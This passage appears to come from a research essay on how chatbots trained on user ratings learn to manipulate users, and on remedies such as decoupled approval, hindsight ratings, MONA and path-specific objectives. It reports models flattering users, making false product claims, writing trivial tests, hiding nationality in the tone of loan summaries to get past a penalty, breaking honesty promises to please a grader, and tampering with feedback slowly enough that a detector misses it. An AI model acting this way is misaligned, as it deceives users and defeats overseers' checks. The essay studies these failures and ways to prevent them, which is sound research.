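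By late 2026, developers were using all three methods, but the published results for long conversations were modest. Naous and colleagues rewarded individual replies, which avoids most of the credit-assignment problem. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a seller over several turns, and it got worse at selling.

Cursor has trained on live users at scale, though it needs large batches because the reward is noisy. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. The refund customer's feedback could also be clearer if the shop asked her after the money was due. This would not help with conversations that have no result to check, such as an evening of companionship.

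### A habit or a goal?

All of these limits depend on a model learning to shape users by trying it and being rewarded. A model could skip that stage if it recognised that the customer was about to rate it and aimed for a high rating. It could then work out from general knowledge of people that lowering the customer's expectations would help, even if it had never given the false warning in training.

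Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning of this kind doesn't normally produce such an aim. In the gradient formula, the reward only scales the update. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded message, and that computation need not refer to the reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. By this definition, the shop's assistant would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose a thumbs-up with no refund over a refund with no thumbs-up.

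Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards it received, without learning to predict how the world will respond. The formula in the refund example is one such method. The argument is not very reassuring about flattery, which can spread as a habit. It is more reassuring about how far the behaviour will extend, because a habit stays close to the situations in which training rewarded it, while an aim can produce new tactics in new situations.

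*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models can learn to want what their grader wants. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. A model that wants what its grader wants usually behaves just like one that wants what its developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader and the developers wanted.

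The researchers trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which each had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

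| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion. The large difference therefore came mostly from the other copy, which became honest once it believed that honesty earned reward. In 14 coding tests about style, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers during training, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

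Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on its tasks for reward raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about its grader, but it is indirect evidence about chatbots, because the graders were automated and the tasks were mostly code. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kind of task they tested. They suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb for satisfying users in ordinary chat, but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

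Their experiments also put the grader and the user in conflict, but a participant rater is both. An equivalent test for the shop's assistant would need to separate what the customer wants from what makes her press thumbs-up. One set of documents might describe customers who want accurate delivery dates but give better ratings for optimistic ones, and another set might describe the reverse.

In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from before and after its training on automatically checked answers. One small project on one model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

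*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats habits and goals together. It proposes that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes the pattern to be selected. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the model predicts will lead to some result, such as a high rating. Training can therefore select both a fixed habit of complimenting people and a motive to be rated highly, and the two compete.

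Whether training favours habits or reward-seeking reasoning may depend on how varied it is, because a habit earns reward only where it happens to work, while working out what the rater rewards can succeed everywhere. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning that starts out rarer can still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

Trait Selection Decomposition, the framework for measuring training pressures that van der Weij and colleagues published through Apollo Research in December 2026, leads to a similar prediction. For the same amount of compute, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

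For ratings, this suggests that the number of different users matters as well as the number of ratings, because a habit that pleases some users will displease others.

Even a model with such an aim need not shape people over a whole conversation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons to expect reward-seekers are also reasons to expect models with related but different aims. A model seeking a high score for the whole conversation would have a reason to send the customer a gloomy warning that she dislikes, but a model seeking a high score only for its present message would not.

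### Which forms of shaping should appear first

The calculations suggest that training should first strengthen tactics that the model already uses often, that bring reward within a turn or two, and that work on most users. Compliments, agreement, a confident tone and a cheerful goodbye fit this description, as do the two best-documented cases from real products, the goodbyes of Meta's chatbot and the flattery of ChatGPT in April 2025.

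Experiments on other kinds of training are consistent with the order. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked features of a model's internal activity while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features that correlated with reward at the start grew stronger, mostly within the first three to five of 20 updates, while accuracy kept improving after that. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that, in models that pick up traits from other models' output, broad, shared changes came before more specific ones. Neither experiment used human ratings, so both are only analogies.

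A model will probably learn to manage users' expectations at the start of a chat later in training, because the reward comes several messages afterwards and the warning may lower reward at first. But models already make ordinary cautious remarks that training can reinforce, so a model in a product with heavy traffic could still learn the behaviour.

Tactics that work only on a small group of users need even more data. If 2 percent of users have a weakness that the model can recognise, and users rate 2 percent of conversations, detecting a gain of 0.10 among those with the weakness takes about a million conversations with each version of the tactic. A small shop does not have that many conversations, but a large product does, so rarity alone would not protect the gameable users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

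Slow tactics suited to one person should be the last to emerge in training, and the assistant could hardly learn them from that person's ratings. She would have to hold about 20,000 conversations with each version of the assistant before her ratings revealed a gain of 0.10. Lowering her standards over a year would be even harder to learn, because each attempt takes a year and training seldom connects a rating to something the assistant wrote months before.

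A model could also reach the same result by learning from millions of other users how to find out what influences a person. It could then apply that skill to a particular user within one conversation, or across many if the product gives it a memory, and the number of ratings she gives would not matter.

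## Which changes to the reward or the rater reduce the incentive, and at what cost?

Scarce ratings stop protecting users if ratings become plentiful, so researchers have also tried to remove the incentive itself. The expression for the gain from shaping, c × (w × Δm − 0.5 × L − d), suggests two ways to reduce it. A developer can lower w, the weight of the user's disposition in the rating, by changing who judges or when, or lower c, the credit that early messages get, by changing the horizon. A developer can also decide whose judgment counts once a conversation has changed the user's mind.

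### Asking someone else

In the worked example, replacing the customer with an outside rater made the plain opening win, 0.75 to 0.70. But the developer then loses information that only the customer has. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that language models can't recover this information on their own. In its tests, a language-model judge tended to rate answers produced without the user's feedback above those produced with it. Training on such a judge's scores might teach a chatbot to ignore what users ask for.

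Outside raters also have weaknesses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model trained in conversations with a simulated user while a separate reward model scored each reply. The model still found ways to inflate its scores, such as asking several questions in one reply. Some of the same tricks had appeared when the model was trained on single replies.

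### Asking about a message the assistant did not send

Decoupled approval can remove some of the incentive while keeping the user as judge. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, starting from the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is, and so may learn to make her easier to satisfy. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training strengthens or weakens only the action it asked about. The horizon is zero because the supervisor's approval should already take long-term consequences into account.

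Suppose the shop's assistant sends one opening and then asks the customer to rate a draft, which may be the same opening or the other one. The formula 0.2 + 0.5q + 0.3m gives these chances of approval:

| Opening she received | Approves the plain draft | Approves the shaping draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Flattery or lowered expectations | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Ordinary training uses the customer's rating of the opening she received, so it compares 0.75 for the plain opening with 0.85 for the flattering one and favours shaping. Decoupled training compares her ratings of both drafts. Flattery raises both ratings by 0.15, so the plain draft scores 0.05 higher whichever opening she received.

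Uesato and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every possible query. Because the system draws the query independently of the action it takes, that amount cancels out of the average update, which is the same as with untampered feedback.

One experiment tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, and the agent can tamper with it by pushing the blocks. An ordinary agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes. An agent trained on approval of its own actions did so in 18 percent, and one trained on decoupled approval in 6 percent, the same rate as an agent whose feedback was out of reach. Penalising the ordinary agent whenever a trained detector noticed tampering did not help. It learned to move the blocks a little at a time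 and tampered in 84 percent of episodes.

A conversation can easily break the assumption behind the proof. A customer who believes the false warning will probably approve of a draft that repeats it and distrust one that contradicts it, so the warning raises the score of messages like itself. Uesato and colleagues accept that such "self-aggrandizing" actions violate their assumption, which they think is too strong for many real settings. Decoupling also makes the rater's job harder, because she has to imagine where a message she never received would have led. The experiments don't show that people could do this well, because the approval came from a program that had learned from the true rewards.

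### Asking later

The refund customer gives a thumbs-up to a false promise before finding out that it is false. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), raters score a conversation after learning what happened next. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and how it turns out.

Researchers trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers on products whose features only the chatbots could see. When the shoppers rated the chatbots immediately, the ratings rose during training while the shoppers' real benefit fell. One model learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B. Benefit was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up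 to 1, for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, although one chatbot left shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence that a rating at the end of a conversation can miss serious harm. But participants chose from a few set questions and read prewritten replies, so the experiment provides no evidence about influence that builds up over a long conversation.

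Hindsight corrects false beliefs about outcomes, but it doesn't restore the rater's earlier mood or preferences, because she has still had the conversation. A simulated outcome in which no money arrives would expose the false promise, but if the money arrived within five days, the false warning would still look harmless unless the customer also learned that most refunds are quick.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to reasoning. Its method continues a line of reasoning to a result that can be checked, then uses that result to reassess the earlier steps. The experiments covered mathematics and human-preference benchmarks.

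### Crediting only the present message

With a horizon of zero, the false warning gets no credit for the customer's later relief, though a single message can still mislead the person who rates it. The drawback is that the assistant has no incentive to do things that help only later in the conversation. For example, a tutor that withholds an answer is rated on the student's immediate annoyance and gets no credit for their later gratitude.

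MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to keep the short horizon without this drawback. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be, made without observing what happens later. A tutor can therefore earn credit for withholding an answer if the overseer understands why that helps, while the false warning earns credit only if the overseer approves of it.

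In one MONA experiment, the model helped set the standard for its own work, which resembles lowering a customer's expectations. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward for valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

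In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, and penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

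This protection disappeared when approval depended on what happened next. The researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as the summary's approval. The model being trained again quickly learned to hide nationality in the tone.

They cite this result as a warning against hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues partly guard against the problem, because the model that simulates the outcome need not be given the conversation, so the chatbot can't bias its predictions. But the chatbot can still influence the rater, who sees both the conversation and the outcome. MONA removes the reward for preparing the user to rate later messages generously, but it cannot prevent a convincing falsehood in a single message, which hindsight feedback helps with. MONA's developers name sycophancy as an example of this second kind of failure.

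MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. The researchers also advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they judged those systems' risks to be limited. They note Richard Ngo's argument that a model trained with a short horizon may still learn to pursue longer-term aims.

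### Scoring as if the user had not changed

A developer could keep the long horizon but exclude changes in the user's state of mind from the score. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) do this with *path-specific objectives*, which score each action as though the delicate part of the situation had followed its default course. In the refund example, this means keeping m at 0.5 whatever the assistant writes. The shaping opening then scores 0.70 and the plain one 0.75. The method also stops penalising honest bad news, so the assistant no longer loses 0.06 for spoiling the customer's mood when it tells her that her guarantee has expired.

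This is difficult because the developer sees only the thumbs-up, not q and m. The paper explains that experiments generally can't measure effects along one path beyond a single step, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. It suggests estimating the default by simulating the user under a trusted policy, applying a rule for how her state usually changes, or holding her state at its starting value.

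The researchers tested all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Each slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it, and none meaningfully reduced accuracy. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change them, and accurate ones show them the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its accidental influence is mild, which is hard to prove for real users.

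The method also discourages useful influence. If a student's beliefs count as delicate, a tutor gets no reward for correcting them.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise recommenders for shifting users' preferences. They train a model on records of users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences. The recommender then earns reward for how much users engage with its choices, and for how well those choices would suit both the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

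| Simulated result | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Fit with starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Fit with preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender lost about 30 percent of its engagement. This result comes from training on the simulated users themselves, which a company couldn't do. When the researchers instead trained and evaluated the recommenders on a learned model of the users, the penalised recommender still scored higher. But the model put the unpenalised recommender's total on the three measures at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36, so it underestimated the harm from the more manipulative system.

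The penalty also discourages good changes that the designer did not list as safe. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of random recommendations, since a random reply to a refund request would be useless.

Shapira and colleagues derive a narrower restriction for language models. Among policies that are no more sycophantic than the model before preference training, they find the one closest to the result of standard RLHF. The method requires a way to identify answers that endorse a user's false belief, and it does not reduce sycophancy that the model had before preference training.

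### Which version of the user should count?

All of these methods depend on choosing which of the user's possible judgments to trust. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose in their 2024 paper on changing rewards. The last column of the table applies each to Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, over three steps starting from his natural state. The answers are the same for Diana, whom a personal trainer can nudge to exercise, because her scores are identical to his.

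| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Does the system influence Bob or Diana? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Yes |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not change them | No |
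| Myopic reward | The person at the present step only | No |
| Privileged reward | One version that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | No |

Any rule that protects Bob also denies Diana her nudge, unless someone decides in advance which version of each person is right.

Training on the user's initial reward, which seems the simplest protection, can lead to *lock-in*. Suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his scores. If he later recovers by chance, the best policy under the initial reward is to turn him back into one. Collecting new scores while he is still a conspiracy theorist may not help, because he will ask to stay one.

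Initial reward can even encourage a system to change the person. Carroll and colleagues show this with the *writer's curse*, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score it −10 at every step. An assistant that maximizes reward according to Derek's initial preferences would still push him into poetry and keep him there.

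Natural shifts reward scores outcomes by the preferences the person would have had without the assistant, which avoids some lock-in. But Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the policy that maximizes this reward still pushes him. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding the assistant from changing how the person's preferences would naturally develop. In most of the examples, the only policy it permits is to do nothing.

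One proposal allows a system to influence a person as long as every version of that person rates having the system at least as highly as not having it. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. A tutor could correct a student's mistake if the student would approve both before and after understanding it. But an objection from one version is enough to block the influence. When Diana is tired, she scores three nudges from her trainer at −300 and three steps of rest at 30, so the trainer can't nudge her, even though she would be delighted when energised.

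Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks rewarding harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that a simple solution may not exist. They are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

One objection is that their examples are tiny and invented. They reply that an example only has to show that an objective can fail. That is right, but an objective that fails for Derek may still suit a particular product. A refund assistant can do its job almost as well if it isn't allowed to change its customers' preferences, but the same rule would prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing much of what it is for.

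Another limitation of these examples, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, is that the people in them can score what the system does but can't say whether they want it to change them. If Diana had hired the trainer to push her when she was tired, her consent would distinguish her case from Bob's. But asking for consent in advance would not protect Derek, because he would gladly agree to become a poet.
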